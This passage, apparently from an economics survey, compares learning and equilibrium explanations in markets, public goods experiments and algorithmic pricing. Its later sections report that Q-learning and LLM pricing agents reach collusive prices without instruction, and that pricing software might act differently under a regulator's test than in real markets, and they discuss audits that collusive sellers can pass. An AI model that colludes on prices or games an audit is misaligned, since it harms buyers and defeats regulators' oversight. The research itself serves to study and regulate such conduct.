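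The result depends on both identifying assumptions. If McDonald's restaurants built up loyal customers over time, last year's restaurants would hurt Burger King's profit directly, and an analyst could mistake its response to the lower profit for a belief about McDonald's. If Burger King misjudged McDonald's even in nearby districts, the estimates of its beliefs elsewhere would be wrong too.

The bias goes in the same direction in a study of Chinese fast food that Aguirregabiria and Jeon review. Xie (2018) examined how many restaurants McDonald's and KFC kept open for 24 hours. The chains had different numbers of restaurants in each area, so they had different sets of options. Xie used this difference, instead of an exclusion restriction, to separate beliefs from payoffs. Xie found that KFC's beliefs about McDonald's were biased, and allowing for this significantly increased the estimated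 effects of competition in some markets.

Most research on how industries evolve nevertheless assumes equilibrium, according to Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan's survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021). A recent example is *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (2025), which extends an estimation method to games by assuming that each firm's beliefs match its rivals' true behaviour.

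### Liquor in Washington State

Washington State ended its monopoly on liquor sales in 2012, and grocery chains with no experience of selling liquor entered the market. Huang, Ellickson and Lovett (2018), as summarised by Aguirregabiria and Jeon, found large price changes that differed from shop to shop over the next two years. Prices also reacted less and less to surprises in recent demand, as one would expect if sellers were learning, because the more they already know, the less they should revise their beliefs after one unusual month.

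To measure how much profit retailers lost through inexperience, Huang and colleagues assumed that every retailer had learned to price optimally by 2016. They used that assumption to infer wholesale costs, worked out the best prices for the other years and attributed the difference between those and the actual prices to learning. By this measure, inexperienced sellers lost up to 13% of their profits by setting the wrong prices.

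This strategy is the same as in the frequency-response study and has the same weakness. If shops were still charging too much in 2016, the analyst would infer costs that were too high. Equally excessive prices in 2012 would then look optimal, and the estimated loss would be too small. Changes in wholesale costs that the model missed would look like learning. The 13% is not directly comparable with the 3.5% for frequency response, which is an average and uses a stricter benchmark that requires knowing rivals' next bids, something even an experienced firm can't do.

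### Electricity in Texas

Hortaçsu and Puller (2008) had data on generators' costs, so they could assess bids in Texas without relying on a period when firms' behavior had settled. Each hour, firms submitted schedules stating how much power they would supply at each price. Small firms, unlike large ones, offered too little extra power as the price rose, and so supplied too little.

Aguirregabiria and Jeon report that small firms' performance improved by about 10% a year, so they were learning, but slowly. Size might matter because a skilled bidding department has large fixed costs that a small firm can't easily recover, according to traders interviewed by Hortaçsu and Puller. In the frequency-response market, by contrast, size was at most weakly related to how often firms moved their bids in the right direction.

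Bidding mistakes did much more damage in Texas than in the frequency-response market. Small firms held back electricity that other plants then had to generate at a higher cost. This caused more waste than large firms' use of market power, so a regulator who looked only for market power would have missed the larger problem.

Hortaçsu, Luco, Puller and Zhu (2017) later studied the same market and estimated how far ahead each firm reasoned about its rivals. They calculated that raising the least sophisticated firms to the level of the median firm would make the market 9% to 16% more efficient. For this estimate, they had to assume that firms with almost vertical schedules, which offered nearly the same amount at any price, did not reason about rivals at all. The cost data showed that those firms were making mistakes but did not show the reason for them.

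## Do contributions to public goods show generosity or unfinished learning?

When Nisan and Noti checked payoff estimates against the amounts that experimenters had set, they assumed that participants cared only about their own earnings. That assumption is much less safe in the *linear public goods game*, where people can give up money to benefit others. The experimenter knows how much each participant earns, but not how much each cares about the others' earnings.

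In the version that Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used, four people each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 to each of the four, so someone who gives $g_i$ earns

$$\pi_i = 20-g_i+0.4\sum_{j=1}^{4} g_j$$

Giving a token costs the giver 0.6 and earns the other three people 1.2 in total. Everyone earns 20 if nobody gives anything and 32 if everybody gives everything, but a person who keeps everything while the others give everything earns 44. Each person always earns the most by giving nothing, so if people care only about their own earnings, the only equilibrium is for nobody to give.

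In practice, people usually start by giving about half of their tokens and give 15% to 25% by the tenth round (Andreoni 1995, *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*). One explanation is that people have *social preferences*, meaning that they care about others' earnings or about fairness, or enjoy giving. Someone gains by giving if they value a token for another person at more than half a token for themselves. If so, play may be near an equilibrium of a game that includes these preferences, and an analyst can estimate how strong they are. Goeree et al. (2002) estimate individual altruism this way, while allowing for mistakes.

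The other explanation is that people are self-interested but haven't yet learned that giving loses them money. An analyst who infers altruism from the early rounds would then be mistaking temporary errors for a preference. This mistake is easy to make because nobody can give less than nothing, so errors can only raise contributions. If half of the players choose at random and the rest give nothing, the average contribution is 5 tokens. It would also be 5 if a quarter gave everything out of generosity and the rest gave nothing.

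The leading version of the first explanation is *conditional cooperation*, which means giving more when others give more. In their simplest forms, the two accounts make different predictions:

| Change to the game | Conditional cooperators who understand it | Self-interested people who are learning |
|---|---|---|
| Computers replace the other players | Giving stops at once | Giving continues until people learn that it doesn't pay |
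| People see what others gave, but not their own earnings | Giving declines as usual | Giving declines more slowly |
| The game unexpectedly starts again | Giving recovers if people expect a fresh start | Giving stays low |

### Removing the reason to be kind

Andreoni tried to measure confusion by removing the group's gain from cooperation. In his experiment, 120 students played ten rounds in groups of five that changed every round. They had 60 tokens each, and a token was worth one cent if kept or half a cent to every group member if contributed. A third of the students played this game as usual. For another third, pay depended on how their earnings ranked in the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 for the lowest. This fixed the group's total pay, so its members couldn't all gain by cooperating. The remaining students saw their ranks but received their ordinary earnings.

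| | Usual game | Ranks shown, ordinary pay | Pay by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given, round 1 | 56% | 46% | 33% |
| Tokens given, round 10 | 27% | 9% | 5% |
| Tokens given, all rounds | 44% | 23% | 13% |
| People giving something, all rounds | 72% | 57% | 26% |

Andreoni attributes giving to confusion when people were paid by rank. He attributes the additional giving to kindness when people saw their ranks but received ordinary pay. The rest could be either. Based on the number of people who gave something, he attributes between 43% and 67% of cooperation to kindness. Based on the number of tokens given, only 23% of giving is clearly kindness and 28% is clearly confusion, so almost half could be either.

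Confusion accounted for 81% of the givers in the first round but only 14% in the last. The number of givers fell only slightly over the first six rounds, apparently because kindness replaced confusion. Andreoni therefore attributes the later decline to "frustrated attempts at kindness" rather than to learning.

However, pay by rank may also have helped people learn faster. In the usual game, giving all 60 tokens costs a player 30 cents, but the other four players' choices can change that player's earnings by up to 120 cents. Such large swings make the cost of giving hard to notice. Pay by rank removes them because everyone in the group receives the same return from the project, so whoever gives the most always comes last. Some of the people Andreoni counts as kind may simply have been slower to learn. The method can also count kind people as confused. One student under pay by rank understood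 the game but gave everything in later rounds to "give others a chance", and so was counted as confused.

### Changing what people see

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, varied the information people received after each round. Their 616 participants played nine rounds in fixed groups of four. Contributions fell from 49% to 18% of tokens among those who saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only what others gave.

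Showing players earnings as well as others' contributions made contributions fall about 1.5 percentage points a round faster than showing others' contributions alone. Anyone who understood the game could have calculated the earnings from the contributions, so the extra information shouldn't have mattered to them. This result favours the learning explanation, although displaying earnings might also have made people think more about money.

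Burton-Chellew and Guérin describe the effect of seeing others' contributions as negligible. Giving fell 0.9 points a round faster with this information than with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval extends to 2.2 points, so the effect could be as large as that of seeing earnings. The comparison condition, in which players saw nothing, had only 21 groups.

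Before the main game, the same people played one round with computers that chose at random. Although nobody else could benefit, 82% contributed something, and the average contribution was 41% of their tokens. After the nine rounds with people, they still contributed between 27% and 35% when playing with computers, depending on what information they had seen. This is strong evidence that much early giving isn't generosity towards the other players.

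How many people misunderstand the game depends on how researchers ask. Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked whether someone who wants to maximise earnings in a single round should consider what others give. Only 25% correctly answered no, but 69% of those people had given tokens to the computers, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee that someone will act on it. *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) discusses experiments in which Wang and colleagues made participants pass a quiz before playing. In one of these, 4% misunderstood the game by Wang and colleagues' measure, but 74% got the question about others' contributions wrong. *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (Fosgaard and Wengström, 2024) adds that Wang and colleagues couldn't show that the quiz had reduced confusion,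 because they had no comparison group with a shorter quiz.

### Learning in a black box

Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in a black box*, studied 236 people who played a public goods game in groups of four without knowing they were playing with others. Participants put coins into a "black box" that returned coins according to a formula they weren't told. In some games each coin returned 0.4 to every player, so giving nothing was best for the giver. In others it returned 1.6, so giving everything was best.

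People searched systematically for better choices. They were less likely to repeat a choice after their earnings fell than after earnings held steady or rose, and when they changed it, they changed it by more. Nax and colleagues found the same patterns among people who knew the rules and saw others' contributions. But conditional cooperators could behave similarly because they respond to how much others give. If someone keeps giving the same amount, their earnings fall only when others give less.

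*The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* avoids this ambiguity by using computer players that choose at random and don't learn. People still moved towards the choice that earned them the most. Researchers have also compared behavioural rules across games with different amounts of information, and found that a rule for raising one's own income explained individual choices best and that conditional cooperation disappeared when the consequences of giving were clearer.

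A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, examined 237 games with 17,940 participants. Contributions fell faster where people had more influence over their own earnings, as one would expect if they were learning from those earnings. The games may also have differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised experiment.

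### Conditional cooperators also revise their beliefs

Giving can decline even if nobody learns about payoffs. Fischbacher and Gächter asked 140 students how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. One randomly chosen member of each group then had to give the amount their answers specified, so the answers had real consequences. They classified 55% of the students as conditional cooperators, who gave more as others gave more, and 23% as free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 12% gave more as others gave more, but only up to a point, and 10% fitted no clear pattern.

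On average, people said they would give 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 tokens for each token in the others' average contribution. Suppose everyone follows this rule and expects the others to repeat their last contributions. If they each start at 8 tokens, they next give 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1, and settle near 1.7. Giving falls even though everyone is willing to reward generosity, because they match it only partly.

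Actual contributions fell more slowly. The same students played ten ordinary rounds and stated what they expected others to give. Each new expectation was a weighted average, with about 57% of the weight on the previous expectation and 42% on what others had just given. When Fischbacher and Gächter combined this rule with the students' tables in a simulation, giving declined much as it did in the experiment. When they instead simulated people who gave exactly what they expected others to give, giving stayed almost constant. The first simulation fits the experiment closely partly because they used the same ten rounds to estimate how people formed and used expectations.

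If those rounds had taught people that giving was a mistake, students who filled in the table afterwards should have been less generous than those who filled it in beforehand. Fischbacher and Gächter found no significant difference, with 18 free riders among the first group and 14 among the second. But Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) later found, in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, that conditional cooperation weakens with experience and that changing beliefs alone can't explain the decline.

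The tables may not measure preferences anyway. Someone who wants only money, but wrongly thinks that the most profitable choice depends on what others do, could fill in the same table as a conditional cooperator. Burton-Chellew and Guérin found that 53% of their participants made this mistake, close to the usual share of conditional cooperators. The similar percentages suggest but don't prove that these are the same people. Also, Fischbacher and Gächter's students had correctly answered ten questions about the game before playing.

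### Starting again

Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, tested the learning explanation by unexpectedly restarting the game after ten rounds. People in fixed groups again gave about as much as in the first round, while people in changing groups behaved more as if they had learned. The experiment was small, with 15 people in fixed groups and 20 in changing ones, and the restart lasted only three rounds.

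The recovery contradicts the simplest learning account, because people who had learned that giving loses money should have kept giving little. But the belief rule that Fischbacher and Gächter estimated doesn't predict a recovery either, because it averages past expectations and past contributions, which are low by the tenth round. For conditional cooperation to explain the recovery, people would also have to believe that earlier contributions don't predict what others will give after a restart.

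Self-interested people might give after a restart to encourage others to give in later rounds, which makes more sense in a fixed group. Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, found that the recovery in contributions disappeared when players couldn't see one another's contributions, so giving couldn't influence anyone. It still occurred when people knew their partners were computers programmed to copy human decisions. Burton-Chellew concludes that self-interest and mistaken beliefs about payoffs can explain the restart effect without altruism. This account is more complicated than learning from earnings alone because it requires people to think strategically about others while misunderstanding the game.

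### Inferring intentions from contributions

In *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) try to infer what people want directly from their contributions. They analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in games of 7 to 30 rounds. They first grouped people whose own and partners' contributions followed similar paths, even if the changes came at different times. They then fitted a model in which each person switches between two hidden *intentions*. Each intention is a set of rewards for giving different amounts, depending on what others have given.

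The model identified familiar types, such as persistent free riders and steady cooperators. It also identified a group of "Switchers", 21.4% of the participants, who changed intention almost every other round on average. Earlier studies had often classified such people as confused or left their behavior unexplained.

The method, *hierarchical inverse Q-learning*, infers rewards under which people's choices would be nearly optimal. Despite its name, it doesn't track people as they learn what pays. Each intention implies the same behaviour from the first round to the last, so the model must treat any change in behaviour as a change of intention. If someone gives generously for four rounds, realises that this loses money and stops, the model will classify this as a switch from a cooperative intention to a selfish one. The model also doesn't account for how many rounds remain, so it would classify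 a planned drop in giving near the end the same way.

The labels don't distinguish generosity from unfinished learning. Hausladen and colleagues call an intention cooperative if it tends to peak when contributions peak, which would also happen if people gave by mistake. Someone testing high and low contributions to see which earns more could look like a Switcher. Switchers made up 41% of people in the 7-round games, 34% in the 10-round games, 10% in the 20-round games and none in the 30-round games. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people may start out uncertain and settle down with experience, which is close to a learning explanation. But the games differed in more than length. The 7-round games had groups of 10 to 100 people, and some of the 20-round games allowed punishment.

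### Separating preferences from adaptation

We can't tell from contributions alone whether people's preferences changed, their beliefs about others changed, or they learned what giving costs them. Replacing the other players with computers helps because it removes the benefit to other people but leaves the player's own payoffs the same. This resembles the exclusion restriction that Aguirregabiria and Magesan used to separate beliefs from payoffs, since both rely on a change that should affect behaviour through only one of the possible causes.

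The evidence from computer partners and from hiding earnings makes it hard to read early contributions as a direct measure of generosity, but it doesn't show that generosity is absent. Even among Burton-Chellew and Guérin's participants, 40% said their main motive was fairness or helping the group. How to sustain giving depends on why people give. Publicising generous contributions should encourage conditional cooperators, but if people give because they misunderstand the payoffs, explaining the payoffs more clearly would make them give less.

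## Do high prices set by learning algorithms show collusion?

High prices set by software, like high contributions to a public good, can have more than one cause. If each seller could earn more today by undercutting the other and neither does, their software may be cooperating, or it may not have learned that undercutting is profitable. Prices may also be high because the sellers' costs are higher than the analyst thinks.

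*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) uses a market with two sellers, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 per unit. A buyer's value for each product is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer chooses whichever product is the better deal, or neither. In the one-period equilibrium, the sellers charge about 0.50 and 0.55.

Suppose the analyst instead sees prices of 0.60 and 0.65. If sellers can set prices only in steps of 0.05, no other pair gives a higher joint profit, so these are the prices a cartel would choose. But they are also equilibrium prices for sellers with costs of 0.25 and 0.35. An experiment could help to separate the explanations:

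| Cause of the high prices | What the rival does if someone forces one seller's price down for a while | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies that punish price cuts | Cuts its own price as a punishment, then gradually raises it | Restrict such strategies |
| Faulty estimates | Doesn't punish, though its price may drift as its profits change | Improve the software or its data |
| Higher costs | Adjusts to the lower price only as far as is profitable at the time | None |

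Slow adaptation can also look like collusion, as it did in the two-firm Cournot market, but in that case the high prices fade.

### Learning to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, started much of the current debate with simulations of *Q-learning*. This algorithm keeps an estimate, $Q(p)$, of what each price *p* earns in the long run. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. After charging *p* and earning a profit of *u*, it updates the estimate:

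$$Q(p)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(p)+\alpha\big[u+\gamma\max_{p'}Q(p')\big]$$

Here *α* is the speed of learning and *γ* is the weight on future profits. In Calvano and colleagues' version, the algorithm keeps separate estimates for each combination of the previous period's prices, so it can learn one reply to a high price and another to a price cut.

Calvano and colleagues found that pricing algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one algorithm cut its price, a limited period of punishment followed, and then prices gradually recovered. The researchers found the same when they varied the number of sellers, made their costs or demand unequal, or added uncertainty.

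The *profit gain* is a common measure of how close sellers are to monopoly. It is 0 at the one-period equilibrium and 1 when joint profit is as high as possible. In the two-seller example, prices of 0.55 and 0.60 are halfway between the competitive and cartel prices, but the profit gain is already 0.72. A high profit gain shows that buyers are paying too much but not why, so we also need to look at how sellers respond when one of them cuts its price.

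Suppose seller 1 cuts its price from 0.60 to 0.50 while seller 2 stays at 0.65. Seller 1's average profit rises from 0.169 to 0.176. If seller 2 then punishes it by charging 0.55 for one period, seller 1 can earn only about 0.160 in that period. Seller 1 gains 0.006 from the cut and loses 0.010 from the punishment, so the cut doesn't pay if seller 1 gives the next period's profit at least 62% as much weight as this period's.

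Researchers disagree about how reliably Q-learning finds such strategies. Hartline and colleagues cite den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), who re-examined the original simulations and concluded that they were not enough to show that these algorithms systematically learn to collude. They also cite Abada and Lambin (2023), who showed that too little experimentation can produce outcomes that only look collusive. In real markets, Assad and colleagues (2020) found that German petrol prices rose substantially after both stations in a local duopoly switched to pricing software, but a price rise alone isn't enough to identify the mechanism.

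Reading the software's code wouldn't show whether it colludes, because nobody programmed it to punish price cuts. A regulator could run a copy of the software and force a price cut, but the copy might behave differently in a test than the original does with data from a real market. Hartline and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

### High prices by mistake

An algorithm without a record of past prices can't learn to punish a price cut, but it can still end up charging high prices. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, compared algorithms that learn only what their chosen price earned with algorithms that also work out what every other price would have earned. When the algorithms ignored future profits, the first kind could end up with prices close to the monopoly level, while the second kind ended up with competitive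 prices.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how such mistakes can persist. Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price. Both earn 3 if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 4 and the other earns 0. The low price is always better for the seller who charges it. Let *α* be 0.1 and *γ* be 0:

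1. Both sellers have been charging the high price, so each algorithm's estimate for it is 3. Occasional experiments with the low price earned 4, and its estimate has crept up to 3.1.
2. Both algorithms switch to the low price. Each now earns 1, and the estimate for the low price falls to 0.9 × 3.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.89.
3. Neither has charged the high price in the meantime, so its estimate is still 3. Both switch back.

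The price war lasts one period. Each algorithm mistakenly compares an old estimate of the high price's profit, made when the rival's price was also high, with a new estimate of the low price's profit, made when the rival's price was low. They make this mistake together because each one's profit depends on both prices, which links their estimates. Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), they prove that it occurs at moderate rates of experimentation when both algorithms experiment equally often.

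With full feedback, each algorithm would also learn in step 2 that the high price would have earned 0. Its estimate for the high price would fall to 2.7, below the 2.89 for the low price, so both algorithms would keep charging the low price. After another period, the estimates would be 2.43 for the high price and 2.70 for the low price. Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that algorithms that update all their estimates at the same speed avoid the trap and learn to stop playing dominated actions.

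The remedy may therefore be a better algorithm or more data, which a platform could supply to its sellers. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, also found that building simple economic reasoning into algorithms with limited feedback changed their prices significantly. However, algorithms that have a record of past prices might still learn to punish rivals, even with full feedback on current profits.

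### When learning favours collusion

In October 2026, Wang and Wu showed in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* how sellers can reach high prices without making mistakes. When sellers compete repeatedly, charging the competitive price forever is one equilibrium, and there can be many others in which the threat of punishment supports higher prices. Wang and Wu ask which of these equilibria survive as the sellers learn.

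They build on Yang and Wu's learning rule, in which players test their beliefs about rivals and experiment more when their payoffs are low. A player whose belief passes the test still replaces it with probability

$$\xi^{f(V)}$$

where *V* is the payoff the player expects in the long run, *f* is an increasing function and *ξ* is a small number. For example, if *ξ* is 0.1 and $f(V)$ is just *V*, a player expecting 2 replaces the belief 1% of the time and a player expecting 3 does so 0.1% of the time. If all players use the same *f*, the rule again favours the equilibria that are best for the worst-off player.

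Wang and Wu apply this to Cournot markets in which firms respond to what they have observed over a fixed number of recent periods. A longer memory never lowers the worst-off firm's expected profit, because it adds strategies without removing any. If firms have enough memory and patience and observe each other accurately enough, the learning rule can be set so that every outcome that persists is more profitable than the one-period equilibrium. With identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to the highest that firms could earn by producing equal amounts.

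The memory needed to deter cheating can be short. In the earlier two-firm market, a member of a cartel can gain about 127 by cheating once. Returning to equilibrium profits for one period costs the cheat 112.5, which is too little to deter it. Two periods are enough if firms give each period at least 67% as much weight as the one before.

Wang and Wu call collusion "inevitable" under these conditions, but the result doesn't apply to all learning algorithms. It depends on firms experimenting less when they earn more, and on someone choosing suitable settings. The firms also need a model of the market and have to coordinate when they update their strategies. The number of possible histories also grows quickly with the number of periods. If two firms each choose among ten outputs, there are 10,000 two-period histories and 100 million four-period ones.

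### Pricing by language models

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents built on large language models also reached high prices without being told to collude. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. As in the original, one prompt led to significantly higher prices and profits than another, but the results were further from monopoly levels than with GPT-4.

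Garra then tried three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but they stayed above the equilibrium level. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' payoffs brought prices under the more collusive prompt close to equilibrium, and they no longer differed significantly from prices under the other prompt. Adding a competitor that set prices at random had the largest effect, lowering prices below the equilibrium for a market with such a competitor.

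A prompt against collusion worked better in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). Pairs of identical, patient agents raised prices by 22% with DeepSeek-R1 and by 57% with a more recent closed model. Pairing different agents weakened the effect. Instructing agents to avoid tacit collusion, without explaining how, lowered prices below the equilibrium level and almost to cost.

These results show that an analyst who infers costs by assuming equilibrium could be badly wrong. The estimated cost would be too high for the agents that kept prices up and too low for the agents told not to collude, although only the wording of their prompts differed.

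### An audit based on swap regret

US courts generally require evidence of an express agreement to find sellers guilty of collusion, and software can reach high prices without one. Hartline and colleagues therefore propose testing whether each seller behaves competitively. A seller passes if its swap regret is low for at least one plausible cost. The regulator doesn't need to know what other sellers intended or see anyone's code.

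Ordinary regret would be too weak a standard. In the two-seller market, suppose seller 2 always charges 0.66, and seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at less than 0.5. Seller 1 charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. Its average profit is about 0.178, more than the 0.177 it could earn with the best single price, so it has no ordinary regret. But charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66 would raise its average profit to 0.191. Swap regret includes this missed profit, and a standard based on it still allows sellers to use private information.

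Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, prove that the problem can arise without private information. One seller can steer a rival that uses a common kind of learning algorithm towards high prices in a substantial share of rounds. Both sellers then earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, and both have vanishing ordinary regret. This can't happen if both have vanishing swap regret.

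The refined audit has four steps:

1. Use the seller's prices, its sales and the probabilities with which its algorithm chose each price to estimate what it would have sold at other prices. Rare prices get more weight, so a sale at a price that the algorithm chose with a probability of 1% counts 100 times.
2. Calculate swap regret for each possible cost. For every price the seller charged, find the most profitable replacement, then add up the gains.
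3. Choose the cost within the plausible range that gives the lowest regret.
4. Add a margin of error. The seller passes if the total is at most twice the target level of regret, *r*.

The original audit required algorithms to try every price some of the time. The refined version allows untried prices, but makes the assumption least favourable to the seller, that each would have sold as much as the next lower price the algorithm might have chosen. A shop can therefore skip $3.00 if it sometimes charges $2.99. A seller that never varies its price would usually fail, because under this assumption it could have charged far more without losing any customers.

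The audit needs a very large amount of data. With *k* possible prices, a highest price of $\bar p$ and a permitted failure rate of *δ*, a sufficient number of rounds is

$$T\ge 2\ln\frac{2k^2}{\delta}\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{m}+1\right)^2$$

where *m* is the lowest probability with which the algorithm chooses any price that it uses. A seller whose regret at its true cost is at most *r*, even with gaps filled unfavourably, then passes with probability at least 1 − *δ*. A seller whose regret is at least 2*r* at every plausible cost fails with at least the same probability.

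With ten prices up to 1, a target of 0.05 and a failure rate of 5%, this comes to about 290 million rounds if *m* is 5%, and 6.8 billion if *m* is 1%. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the audit is better suited to online markets with very frequent sales, and leave open whether a better method would need less data.

Failing the audit doesn't prove collusion. The audit fails strategies that punish price cuts, but it also fails algorithms stuck with faulty estimates, and it can fail even a seller that charges too little. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because good learning algorithms are easy to obtain, so a seller has little legitimate reason to use a bad one.

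### How high prices can pass

The audit can also pass sellers that it should fail. Hartline and colleagues simulated the two-seller market with Q-learning algorithms that had no record of past prices. After a million rounds, most of the 100 simulations had settled at the cartel prices of 0.60 and 0.65.

Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.006, it would fail if the regulator knew its cost and pass if the plausible range included 0.3. The sellers hadn't lied, since both algorithms used the correct costs. (The example leaves out the margin of error. These algorithms experimented so rarely that the margin would be about 150 at a 5% failure rate, so every seller would fail the full test.)

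More data wouldn't solve the problem. If seller 2 charges 0.65 and prices move in steps of 0.05, then 0.60 is seller 1's best price at any cost between about 0.21 and 0.31. Even a regulator that knew demand perfectly couldn't tell whether seller 1 has a cost of 0.1 and is charging too much or has a cost of 0.25 and is competing.

Information about costs would help. Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in the market, and that third-party pricing software keep a log of the costs that sellers enter. In the simulation, such a log would show a cost of 0.1, and the seller would fail the test. A seller could enter a false cost, so the regulator would also need invoices or other evidence to check the log.

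Changes in prices can also help reveal collusion. Suppose the sellers spend part of the record at 0.50 and 0.55 and the rest at 0.60 and 0.65. Seller 1's lower price is optimal only for costs between about 0.05 and 0.15, and its higher price only for costs between 0.21 and 0.31. No single cost fits both, so an occasional price war makes high prices harder to explain as competitive. But the audit assumes that costs never change, and a competitive seller whose cost rose from 0.1 to 0.25 could produce the same record.
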